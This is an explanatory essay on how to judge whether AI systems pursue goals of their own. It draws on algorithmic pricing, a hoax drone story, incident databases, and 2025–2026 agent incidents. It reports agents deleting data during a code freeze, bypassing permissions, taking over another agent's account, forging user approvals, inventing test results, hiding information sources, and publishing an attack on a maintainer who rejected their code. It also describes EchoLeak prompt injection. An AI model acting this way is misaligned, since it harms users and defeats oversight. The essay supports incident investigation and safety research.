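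The pair of algorithms also passes the test of group adaptation that the trading programs in the Flash Crash failed. A five-second pause stopped the fall in the E-mini, whereas in 92 percent of sessions the pricing algorithms returned to their usual prices from any starting point. Each finished strategy is a table with 225 entries, so a long enough list of rules can still describe it, but "keep prices high and punish cuts" is much shorter and predicts most of what happens. When the researchers paired algorithms with unfamiliar partners, the profit gain fell to about 20 percent and then recovered quickly. The algorithms kept learning while they traded, so not all of the adaptation came from earlier training.

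This makes the algorithms the clearest goal-directed systems among the cases so far, but their designers gave them that goal. Firms told the software to maximize profit and it did, so the behavior isn't specification gaming. It isn't misaligned from the firm's point of view either, though customers bear the cost. The algorithms took no resources outside the market and had no means of resisting their owners. They left no trace of an agreement because they never made one, which would frustrate a regulator but isn't concealment.

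It is uncertain how far the simulation applies to real markets. Learning took hundreds of thousands of periods, which would be several years even if each period lasted only a few minutes. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from German gas stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Two of the four researchers summarize the work under the same title (Clark and Ershov, 2023).

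Stations don't announce that they have installed such software, so the economists looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified, mostly in the summer of 2017. Adopters may differ from other stations in other ways, so the economists estimated the effect using the share of each brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that a brand's headquarters often helps pay for new technology.

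Adoption raised profit margins by about 15 percent, and the effect was much larger where stations had competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 percent higher where all had adopted than where none had. Where all stations had adopted, each also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase, a pattern that resembles the punishments in the simulation.

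The German results are good evidence that the software weakened competition, but weaker evidence of how it did so. A programmer could produce much the same pattern without any learning by writing the rule "match every cut at once." Clark and Ershov note that the data don't show which software each station used. If competitors had the same supplier, its program might have coordinated their prices centrally. Harrington (2024) reports that German stations had widely adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. Outsiders haven't been able to run this software with altered memory or foresight, as Calvano and colleagues could with theirs, so most of the five signs can't be checked.

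### The secret language that wasn't secret

In 2017 researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to negotiate over books, hats and balls. The items had different values for each bot, and both bots scored zero if they failed to agree within ten rounds, according to a timeline in BOOM's *How the story of Facebook shutting its AI after bots invent own language unfolded*. The researchers didn't reward the bots for using ordinary English, which WTOP's *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* (2017) called a programming mistake. The bots drifted into a repetitive shorthand. For example, "i i can i i i everything else" meant roughly that the speaker would take three items and leave the rest, according to Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026).

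The researchers wanted bots that could talk to people, so they changed the experiment to require English. The technology site Co.Design reported this fairly accurately on July 14. In the following days Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg quarreled in public about the dangers of AI, and at the end of the month other outlets covered the bots' odd conversation and reported that Facebook had shut its AI down. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) quotes a newspaper's question, "Are machines taking over?" Many Indian outlets used a wire story that relied on Tech Times, which had relied on the site Inquisitr. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected on July 31 that changing the parameters of an experiment is not the same as unplugging an AI.

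The shorthand was a case of specification gaming at most. It didn't depend on who was reading, and more efficient communication between the bots explains it without any wish for privacy. The bots' negotiating tactics were more interesting. The Independent reported that they pretended to want an item so that they could later appear to sacrifice it. According to BOOM, they simulated how a conversation might continue and chose replies likely to end in a good deal. Feigning interest is a deceptive instrumental step, although bluffing is normal in negotiation and the researchers had set the goal. The stories about a robot uprising missed this, and so did The Register when it dismissed the pair as "dumb bots".

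### The drone that nobody flew

The story of the US Air Force drone had less evidence behind it. At a conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, its chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites but needed a human operator's approval for each attack. In the account quoted in Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), the drone killed the operator for refusing permission. After its trainers penalized this, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

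The Royal Aeronautical Society included the remarks in its conference write-up, and a screenshot spread on Twitter. On June 2 the society added a correction saying that Hamilton had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force said it had conducted no such simulation. In *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed*, Tuquero (2023) found that an Instagram video was by then presenting the drone's behavior as fact. Even some reports of the denial kept the original wording, including Al Arabiya's *US Air Force denies reports of AI-controlled drone simulation that ‘killed’ operator* (2023), which described what happened "when the drone decided to kill its operator."

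The imaginary drone shows adaptation, instrumental steps and resistance more clearly than any real machine considered so far. It is essentially an armed version of Russell's coffee robot. When one way of stopping the human from interfering is penalized, the system uses another that is not. The story fits the threat model so well because it illustrates that model, so counting it as evidence would mean counting the argument twice. Hamilton said that the Air Force did not need to run the experiment to know that the outcome was plausible. He may be right, but to run a real simulation, someone would have had to include the operator and the tower as targets, let the drone score without approval, and give it enough trials or foresight to discover that attacking them would help it score. Those details would have made it possible to judge what the drone was doing.

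Outlets made the chatbot story false by retelling a routine change to an experiment as an emergency shutdown. The drone story was wrong from the start because Hamilton himself had presented the scenario as a simulated test, and it spread before it was corrected. Both stories described a machine with a motive. Batra told Kahn that people want to see agency in systems that have ordinary mechanical explanations. He also pointed out that the internet text used to train chatbots probably includes coverage of his 2017 experiment. A later bot that writes about wanting a private language may be repeating that coverage.

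## What the incident databases count, 2018 to 2026

An incident database is a public collection of reports of harm or near-harm involving AI or automation. The largest ones depend on news outlets, as did the stories about Facebook's chatbots and the Air Force drone, and they cover far more cases than anyone could investigate as thoroughly as engineers investigated Ariane 5. Very few entries are labeled as cases of an AI system pursuing goals of its own, but news reports seldom contain the evidence needed to justify that label or rule it out.

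### From hand-picked lists to automatic collection

In 2018 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published a timeline of several dozen AI failures. They seemed to be becoming rapidly more frequent and severe, but a hand-picked list can't really establish either trend. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, instead classified a newer set of examples by their consequences, how preventable they were, the stage of development at which they arose, and their "agency," meaning how far people intended the failure, on a scale from accidental to malicious. They coded the Therac-25 overdoses as negligent and the Flash Crash as both accidental and malicious.

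None of these codes describes what the software was pursuing, if anything. One example is a personnel system that was "unstoppable" in dismissing an employee wrongly flagged as superfluous. A program that carried out each step of a dismissal automatically, with no step for canceling it, would be just as unstoppable as one that resisted being stopped.

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020 and is modeled on aviation's shared archive of accidents and near-accidents, which has helped make flying safer. Experts disagree about what AI is, so the database's editors accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the working definition of an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated." Because the harm need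 only be alleged, editors can include an event before anyone has established that the AI system caused it.

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, counts 362 incidents in the database for 2025, up from 233 for 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that the numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026.

The OECD runs a larger collection almost entirely by machine. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm), and unrelated news.

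In early October 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards. The hazard category is very loose. One hazard from October 4 involved no action by an AI system, only a conference appearance by SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, who warned that superintelligent AI could become "super dangerous."

### What the totals measure

Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, warns against reading these figures as a rate of harm. The database added 148 entries in May, June and July 2026, and at least 15 of them are about faked images and videos in Kosovo. Reports about an election there had led Atherton to search past local news for more cases. Atherton's group for AI agents and cybersecurity has 11 entries from the same three months. It might have been the larger group if Atherton had spent that time searching for older cases involving AI agents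 instead.

According to the OECD's front page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, although they seem to be getting more attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and treats changes in each theme's share as changes in media coverage. TIME reports that Simon Mylius, whose work produced one of the main classifications of the AI Incident Database, is helping to develop a way to interpret such noisy data, drawing on disease surveillance.

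A single entry can also cover many events. Paeth and colleagues describe accidents involving the same model of self-driving car, some caused by unexpected braking and others by a misread stop sign. The available reports often lack the technical details needed to tell such accidents apart, so investigators group them together.

News coverage could make a count of misbehaving AI systems too high or too low. Hoffmann (2025) notes in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that the AI Incident Database overrepresents incidents that grab attention or fit current debates, and incidents in which an AI system disobeys its owner do both. But journalists rarely hear about an AI agent that breaks a rule inside a company without visible damage, and are even less likely to hear about one that successfully hides what it did.

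### A category for AI systems with their own goals

The AI Incident Tracker, a project of the MIT AI Risk Repository, uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries into seven risk domains and 24 subdomains. An earlier version of the repository's *Risk Classification Overview* put 35 percent of incidents under malicious actors and 22 percent under system safety, failures and limitations. Malicious actors accounted for 57 percent of the incidents reported in 2025. Of the 426 incidents in that domain, 329 involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

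These two domains are still the largest in the MIT AI Risk Repository's current charts. The share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share due to fraud rose every year. A large number of deepfake scams reduces every other category's share, so the decline doesn't mean that AI systems failed less often.

Subdomain 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values," is the most relevant here. An older breakdown, on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, covers 988 incidents but gives figures for only the five largest subdomains, which don't include 7.1. The system safety domain, which contains 7.1, has 261 incidents, and 253 of these are in subdomain 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness." That leaves at most 8 incidents for the domain's other four subdomains, so 7.1 has less than 1 percent of the total and may have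 none.

The set of 988 probably dates from early 2025. Hoffmann reports that the database held more than 1,200 incidents later that year, 279 of them added since January. The set of 988 therefore leaves out most of the AI agent incidents of 2025 and 2026.

Category 7.1 is small, but its definition starts broadly, with AI systems that act in conflict with ethical standards or human goals, especially those of designers or users. MCAS acted against its pilots' goals every time it wrongly lowered the nose, so it would qualify on a literal reading. The rest of the definition is about gaming rewards, deception and seeking power, which suggests a much narrower category. A classifier that followed the narrower reading would put MCAS in 7.3 with the other ordinary faults.

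Two other fields look at first like a better way to find machines with goals. One gives the main cause of each incident as AI, human or other, and the other gives the intent. The set has 416 intentional incidents but only 289 whose main cause is human or other. Even if all 289 were intentional, at least

416 − 289 = 127

incidents must have both labels, "AI" and "intentional." At most 8 of these can be in subdomain 7.1. The definition's own example of an intentional risk is an AI system that someone has deliberately programmed to deceive, so the intention can belong to a person even when the listed cause is AI.

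The tracker's model also has to assign each incident to a single subdomain. If criminals direct an AI agent to break into a company, the incident will probably be classified under malicious actors, even if the agent is skilled at getting around obstacles. The largest domain may therefore contain some of the most goal-directed systems in the database. Atherton similarly groups AI-assisted layoffs with an allegation that fuel-pricing software helped California gas stations coordinate higher prices. Both are listed as economic harms, although the pricing algorithms that Calvano and colleagues studied were clearly goal-directed.

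### How well the classifier works

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of the method on 10 incidents. Two reviewers independently labeled each incident from its reports, then settled their disagreements. The researchers compared the labels from eight language models with this consensus.

The reviewers often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. With the original instructions, four of the eight models scored below zero for the level of risk. The models did better at choosing domains and subdomains, where most came close to the reviewers' level of agreement.

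After the researchers clarified the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on all five classifications. But they had developed the clarifications using the same 10 incidents, so this result may be too optimistic. They plan to set aside separate incidents for later checks.

The test says almost nothing about whether the tracker can recognize subdomain 7.1, since only two of the 10 incidents came from the system safety domain. Small error rates also matter a great deal in a rare category. Suppose that 8 of every 1,000 incidents really belong in 7.1, and that a classifier finds 80 percent of them but wrongly adds 1 percent of the rest. The category will then contain about

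0.8 × 8 + 0.01 × 992 = 6.4 + 9.9 = 16.3

incidents, and only 39 percent of them will belong there. A classifier that never used the label at all would be right 99.2 percent of the time.

### Six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied how the harms in the same database came about. She identified six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents, then tested them on a random sample of 200. In three of them, someone intends harm and designs an AI system to do damage, misuses one that has a legitimate purpose, or attacks one. In the other three, the harm is unintentional. The AI system fails, the people overseeing it fail to correct it, or it works as intended but does harm because of the setting people use it in. Hoffmann calls this last mechanism integration harm.

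AI failure was the most common mechanism, contributing to 89 of the 200 incidents. In one of Hoffmann's examples, an Arkansas program used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. The algorithm made mistakes for more than 19 percent of them, and neither the agency nor the vendor noticed until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. In another 48 incidents, someone clearly intended harm, but Hoffmann couldn't tell whether they had misused an existing model or built one for the purpose. If the reports often don't identify the kind of system involved, they are unlikely to include enough detail to determine what it was pursuing.

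An AI system that pursues a goal by unwanted means doesn't fit easily into any of the six, because the harm may be unintended and the system may be working very well. Integration harm comes closest. For example, Starbucks used an algorithm to match workers' shifts to expected customer numbers, and it gave them erratic hours, often at short notice. The algorithm adapted to forecasts and served an objective that took no account of the workers. But Hoffmann mentions no forbidden means and describes the algorithm as prioritizing the company's savings, so it was apparently pursuing the goal Starbucks had given it.

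The failures of oversight include car crashes in which driver-assistance software handed control back to the driver less than one second before impact. A rule that returns control whenever the software can't handle the situation would produce this timing, although out of context it looks like an attempt to shift the blame. Nothing in Hoffmann's account suggests that the handover depended on who would be held responsible.

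### Entries that raise the question

Recent titles in the AI Incident Database show how much the evidence varies. In Incident 1561, an unmanned US Navy vessel reportedly capsized a support boat after someone sent it a command by mistake, which suggests an ordinary fault. In Incident 1556, a user of the social network X reportedly got a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in digital tokens by writing a prompt in Morse code, so the goal behind the transfer was the user's.

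Incident 1542 is a better candidate. An AI agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of an alignment director at Meta despite commands to stop. This could be resistance, but the facts known so far also fit the looping program with the broken cancel button. An investigator would need to know whether the commands reached the agent and whether it did anything to avoid them. Some newer collections, such as the Loss of Control Observatory and the incident list from the evaluation group METR, focus on this kind of behavior.

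The OECD monitor has an entry from October 3, 2026, that shows more of the five signs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was competing in a tournament for programs that play the video game StarCraft. It downloaded Stardust, a strong human-written program, and ran it instead of its own code. The organizers rolled back its code in response. Running a better player is useful only for winning, so this looks like an instrumental step. It is also a modest form of acquisition.

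The summary omits GPT-6 Astra's instructions, whether it turned to Stardust after its own program had lost, which would be adaptation, and whether it disguised what it had done. If the model knew the rule and broke it to win, it was gaming the tournament, but if its instructions never mentioned the rule, it may have thought it was reusing public code, as programmers often do.

The monitor's fields can't resolve this. They include the industry, the type of harm, the people affected and how independently the AI system acted. One possible label for the system's task is "goal-driven organisation," but the monitor's software gave that label to a Tesla robotaxi that had trouble detecting small animals at night. The AI Incident Database hosts a classification called Goals, Methods, and Failures, but the goals it records are the purposes for which people built the systems. The classification covered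 188 incidents in 2024, according to Paeth and colleagues.

### What a report would have to contain

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what investigators would need in order to determine why an AI agent caused harm. It divides the possible causes into factors built into the system (such as its training), factors in its surroundings (such as a malicious web page), and "cognitive errors" (such as misunderstanding a request). The paper uses this last term to describe observable flaws, without assuming a humanlike mind.

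Their main example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers discovered and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for a request from its user, or it may have recognized that they came from someone else and followed them anyway. The public accounts fit both explanations. To decide between them, an investigator would need the email, the prompts that Copilot processed, any reasoning it wrote down, and the details of its defenses.

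Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping three kinds of records. Activity logs contain everything that went into and came out of the model and the code around it. System documentation identifies the exact version and settings, and tool records show what the agent could reach and what happened when it tried. Much of this can be applied directly to the five signs:

| Sign | Records needed | Ordinary explanation to rule out |
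|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Every attempted action and each tool's response, in order | A programmer wrote a rule for retrying |
| Instrumental steps | The assigned task, the agent's written reasoning, and reruns in which the step is useless | The agent was distracted, as with the useless key |
| Acquisition | The access that people granted, and how the agent got anything more | Someone set the permissions too broadly |
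| Resistance | When a stop command reached the agent, and what it did next | The command never arrived |
| Concealment | What the agent knew, what it reported, and who it expected to read the report | The agent lacked accurate information |

The original instructions are especially important, because they show whether a person supplied the goal and whether anyone had forbidden the means. Reruns, like the one with Ariane's software, require the same model version, settings and surrounding code, so they usually need the developer's cooperation.

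Written reasoning can be the most direct evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose reasoning included a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code. But they caution that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its actions. They also cite evidence that strongly penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the behavior.

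These records may not last long enough to be useful. In 2025, Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI allowed some customers to have nothing stored. The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so it can easily miss a later investigation or file it as a separate event.

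## AI agents in everyday use, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, which sells AI tools for building software, deleted a software company's live database of records on more than 1,200 executives. It did so during a code freeze, when a team has agreed to change nothing. The story broke on the social network X and attracted so much attention that Replit had to update its agent, according to *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026).

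An agent that deletes data during a freeze has gone against its users' wishes, but the deletion alone doesn't show why. The agent may have lost track of the freeze or misjudged what a command would do, which would be ordinary faults. The deletion would be an instrumental step if it served another goal, such as getting a program to run. People who report such accidents on X often post only a screenshot, which is rarely enough to tell which explanation is right.

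Shaffer Shane and two colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London systematically searched X for reports of this kind. They wanted evidence from ordinary use because laboratory experiments on scheming can be artificial and databases built from news stories tend to miss technical incidents in which nobody gets hurt.

### From 3.39 million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a term suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. The terms ranged from "reward hacking" to "yikes" and "skynet." A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline cases, then discarded the posts that clearly had nothing to do with scheming. This left 183,420 posts, about one in 18.

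Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model from Anthropic, read the text and screenshots of each remaining post and scored the strength of the evidence from 0 to 9. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those that described the same event, which left 698 "scheming-related" incidents.

That label covers more than scheming, which has to be both covert and misaligned. The researchers also counted behavior with only one of these features, so an agent that openly ignores an instruction qualifies. A score of 5 means that a transcript or screenshot clearly shows such behavior and a mundane explanation is less plausible, but the evidence is partial, the behavior is minor or the post's credibility is in some doubt. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. Only 30 incidents reached 7, which the scoring instructions describe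 as evidence that would concern a skeptical expert.

Merging duplicate posts was difficult. The largest group had 112 posts, all about the agent that kept deleting the emails of Meta's alignment director. The method worked less well for Replit, where the researchers counted five posts as five separate incidents. Going by the descriptions, two of these posts report the deletion of the executives' database, which happened before the collection period. Two others report a later case in which Replit's agent wiped a codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of accidents involving several companies' agents. These errors add only about three incidents to the total, and the researchers acknowledge that their count could be slightly too high or too low.

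Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked the AI grader, Claude, against two human experts who scored 52 posts. Agreement was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Claude and the experts' consensus, on a chance-corrected scale like the one used to test the AI Incident Tracker. Claude was also the most consistent of the nine models they tested when it scored the same posts again.

But the researchers had picked the 52 posts to include examples of every behavior they had found, so the check is weak evidence of how often Claude gives a high score to one of the far more numerous posts that don't deserve it. The first month's figures set a rough limit on such mistakes. In that month, 65 incidents came from 31,159 screened reports, a rate of 0.21 percent. If all 65 were mistakes and Claude went on making mistakes at the same rate, it would have produced about 380 false incidents over the whole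 period, more than half of the total. About 112 of those would fall in the last month, which had 53,449 screened reports. The researchers counted 319 incidents that month, so roughly 207 would still be real. A steady error rate could therefore badly inflate the total, but it can't explain the growth. A change in the posts could explain it, if newer ones showed complicated agent failures that are easier to mistake for scheming.

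### A fivefold rise, then a fall

Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, screened reports grew 1.7-fold and posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction grew 1.3-fold, so more talk about scheming doesn't explain the rise by itself.

The number of incidents also depends on how much people use AI agents, how often the agents misbehave per hour of use, and how likely a user is to post good evidence of it. Suppose that over these five months use tripled and users became 1.5 times as likely to post. These two changes would multiply incidents by 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, so misbehavior per hour of use would need to rise by only 9 percent to give the observed increase. These figures are invented, but nobody outside the AI companies has the real ones. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list new agents and agent software released in those months, and say they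 can't separate a growing tendency to misbehave from growing use or changes in reporting.

Their work was a prototype for the Loss of Control Observatory, which the same center runs with money from the UK AI Security Institute. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives the Observatory's figures for the summer, including a total of 1,664 incidents by August 9. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) emphasizes that July's count was nearly double June's. The daily rates give a different impression when they include the earlier study:

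| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| October 12 to November 12, 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| February 9 to March 12, 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to August 7, 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

July's surge mostly brought the rate back to its late-winter level. Shaffer Shane and colleagues estimated that incidents grew by about 47 percent a month during their study. If that growth had continued, and if the Observatory still counts incidents the same way, July would have had about 60 a day. Agents have become more capable and more widely used since March, so a return to March's count is hard to read as evidence of a steadily growing tendency to scheme.

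The Observatory's data are also poor evidence that the problem has leveled off. Eastern Eye reports that software developers posted most of the 2026 cases, and that the Observatory thinks it is missing many others. For a case to be posted, someone has to notice the behavior, find it remarkable and be free to share it, and confidentiality rules can keep developers at companies from posting their transcripts.

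### Misread instructions and invented results

The most destructive incidents are mostly poor evidence of a goal. In one, a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear the cache, a set of temporary files. It ran its deletion command on the whole drive instead of one project folder and destroyed years of photographs and client work. This was an ordinary fault, because the agent had no obstacle to get around and the extra deletions didn't help it with anything.

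An outage at Amazon's cloud-computing business is a little closer to purposeful behavior. An internal coding agent called Kiro chose to delete and rebuild a software environment as the best way forward, and the service was down for 13 hours. The deletion was a means to an end, but the public details don't show that anyone had forbidden it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that limited ability may explain the more severe harms in their collection better than scheming does. This weakens any argument for a hidden aim based on the amount of damage.

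Another large group of cases involves invented results. One AI system reported profits and win rates for a trading strategy it had never tested. Another, running on the Chinese model Kimi, was asked to start Claude Opus, failed, and then pretended to be Claude Opus for seven hours. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, told a user for months about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist.

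These statements were false, and users reasonably felt deceived. But a language model produces text that fits the conversation, and invented numbers fit a request for test results better than no answer does. The trading figures would presumably have been the same whoever was reading them, so they don't count as concealment.

Descriptions of these cases often use words such as "admitted" and "confessed." The AI system with the trading results later wrote that it had made them up "to sound authoritative," but it could have produced that explanation just because it fit the conversation. A user who asks an agent why it lied has already suggested most of the answer, much as Nim the chimpanzee's trainers cued his signs. Another agent recommended a design that kept it at the center of a system, then "admitted" to a "control bias" when the user challenged it. Without a record of the agent's original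 reasoning, or a comparison with what it recommends when another program would be at the center, the admission provides almost no evidence of a drive for control.

A coding agent called CofounderGPT repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault in a dashboard, then produced fake data that made the fix appear to work. This looks more like goal-directed misbehavior than inventing trading profits does, because the fake data protected an earlier false claim from discovery. To test whether the agent made up data for that purpose, an investigator could give it the same dashboard after an honest report that the fix had failed, and see whether it still did so.

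### Agents that found another way

A better candidate for goal-directed behavior is an AI system that recognized that a restriction stopped it from deleting files and found another way to delete them, against the user's wishes. The system adapted, probably in a way that no programmer had written in advance, since the restriction was there to prevent the deletion. An agent could also mistake a restriction for a technical fault and look for another route out of ordinary diligence. That explanation is less convincing for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. According to one post, Codex noted in its written reasoning that it only had permission to read files, then wrote one anyway.

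Another agent's operator revoked its access to the chat service Discord, and the agent took over a different agent's account and kept posting. If the post is accurate, the agent showed three of the five signs: it adapted to an obstacle, acquired access that nobody had given it, and defeated an attempt to restrain it. The summary doesn't include the agent's instructions. If it had a standing order to post updates, it was in the same position as a coffee robot that always has another cup to deliver. An investigator would also want to know whether the agent had any indication that the cutoff was deliberate.

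In two other cases, an agent acquired something while doing an assigned job. One agent, told to create a demonstration account with realistic data, changed the live database to give the account a paid subscription. Another, told to fetch a verification code, ignored repeated commands to stop, signed up for an email service using its user's address and started to obtain credentials for itself. Both acquisitions may have been steps toward the assigned task; a mailbox, for example, is useful for receiving codes. If so, the agents used forbidden means to complete a task, as Russell's coffee robot does, and there is no sign that they wanted subscriptions or mailboxes for other purposes.

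The forged approvals are the strangest incidents in the collection. In one, Claude wrote a message approving the release of a website, treated it as coming from its user, and released the site. It later insisted that the user had written the message. According to Sina, the Observatory's July cases included one agent that forged an order to delete a source-code directory by imitating its user's writing style, and another that made up an authorization for a task that its rules required a human to approve.

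There is also a mundane explanation for this. Language models learn to continue conversations, including the other person's lines, so a model could write the user's next reply by mistake and then be unable to tell it from a real one. If it later claimed that the user gave permission, the claim would be false because the model had no accurate record. The content of the invented replies could help tell the explanations apart. If the model only loses track of who is speaking, some replies should refuse permission or ask for something irrelevant. If nearly all of them approve whatever the agent was about to do, and they appear mostly where a rule requires approval, the forgery looks like a step toward the agent's goal. The posts on X can't settle this, because hardly anyone would share a transcript in which an agent invented a refusal and harmlessly stopped.

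The most direct evidence of concealment comes from Google's Gemini. It mentioned that a user had worked with a software tool called Alembic, a fact it had taken from stored personal data. When the user asked how it knew, Gemini planned in its written reasoning to hide the source, then answered that it had made a logical guess. In this case, the falsehood did depend on someone asking. But written reasoning can be unreliable, and Gemini could also have given the cover story because its developer had instructed it not to discuss stored data, which would make the developer partly responsible for the concealment.

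The researchers also noticed many coding assistants that released code after being explicitly told not to. They suggest that training may have given the assistants an implicit goal of coding, which the assistants protect against restrictions. A habit would also explain these posts. If releasing the code was usually the last step in training, an assistant might do it without pursuing a goal, as GPT-OSS-20B sometimes picked up a useless key. When someone blocks the release, an assistant with the goal should look for other routes, while one with the habit should give up more often.

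### The matplotlib case

The only incident to score 8 began with a rejected piece of code. In February 2026 an AI agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a chart-drawing library for the programming language Python with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model act through online accounts with little supervision. Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, rejected the code.

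In his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that the project requires a human to take part in new contributions. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to make the change. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth including.

The agent answered the rejection with a link to its own blog, where it had published an attack on Shambaugh of about 1,100 words. In the reply, which a programmer's blog reproduces (Willison, 2026), the agent wrote, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The attack accused Shambaugh by name of gatekeeping and, he says, contained obvious factual errors. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

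Many readers suspected that a person had written or ordered the attack. Activity records from the code-sharing site GitHub show the agent working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It published the attack 8 hours in and later published an apology. Shambaugh took this activity as good evidence that the agent was running without a human at the keyboard, though the records can't show what instructions it had received beforehand.

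The agent's owner then came forward anonymously. In the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the owner describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix faults in scientific software. The owner had told the agent to blog often and usually answered its questions in a few words, such as "you respond, dont ask me." The owner denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and claims to have said only "you should act more professional" after the agent reported negative reactions. According to The Decoder, the owner apologized to Shambaugh but did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

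The owner also published the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to let humans or AI bully it, and not to be "an asshole." OpenClaw agents can edit this file, and the owner didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh put the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75 percent, that the owner ordered or approved the attack at 20 percent, and that a human was posing as an AI at 5 percent.

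Shaffer Shane and colleagues gave the case its high score partly because the agent seemed to act outside its instructions and its owner's intentions. Shambaugh thinks the attack followed from the agent's instructions, and his reading fits the file better. An agent told to blog, to handle disputes itself and never to stand down needs very little further prompting to write an angry post about a rejection. According to the owner, though, nobody suggested putting public pressure on the person who had refused the code.

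The idea of attacking a maintainer is the best evidence of an instrumental step, because an attack helps to get code accepted only if it changes somebody's mind. The agent also posted the link to its essay where the maintainers would see it. Some posts on X reported that it had resubmitted the code under a different persona, which would be adaptation and possibly concealment. But rejected contributors have published many indignant essays online, and a model playing a combative role could have produced a similar one without using it as a means to an end. The apology doesn't settle the question. An agent trying to get its code accepted might have dropped a tactic that was backfiring, and a model playing a role might have changed its tone because its owner told it to. A rerun in which an automatic check rejects the code would be more informative, because an essay can't change the result of an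 automatic check.

Whichever explanation is right, the agent was opposing a decision about its code, not an attempt to switch it off. After Shambaugh asked the owner to shut it down, its GitHub account became inactive, and Shambaugh does not report that the agent tried to prevent this.

Coverage of the affair produced a second set of false statements about Shambaugh. The technology site Ars Technica withdrew an article containing quotations he never wrote and acknowledged that an AI tool had made them up. He guesses that a chatbot couldn't open his blog, which blocks such programs, and generated plausible sentences instead. This fabrication is the same ordinary fault as the invented trading results, and it also damaged the public record about him.

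### METR's list of 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much shorter than the Observatory's list but has better evidence for some of its entries. It contains 44 cases in which METR judged that an AI agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR found 18 of them in its own tests of what models can do, not in everyday use. An AI agent found 24 more by searching public documents, and METR believes that most of these happened during real work. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehavior, which removes one common objection to laboratory evidence of scheming.

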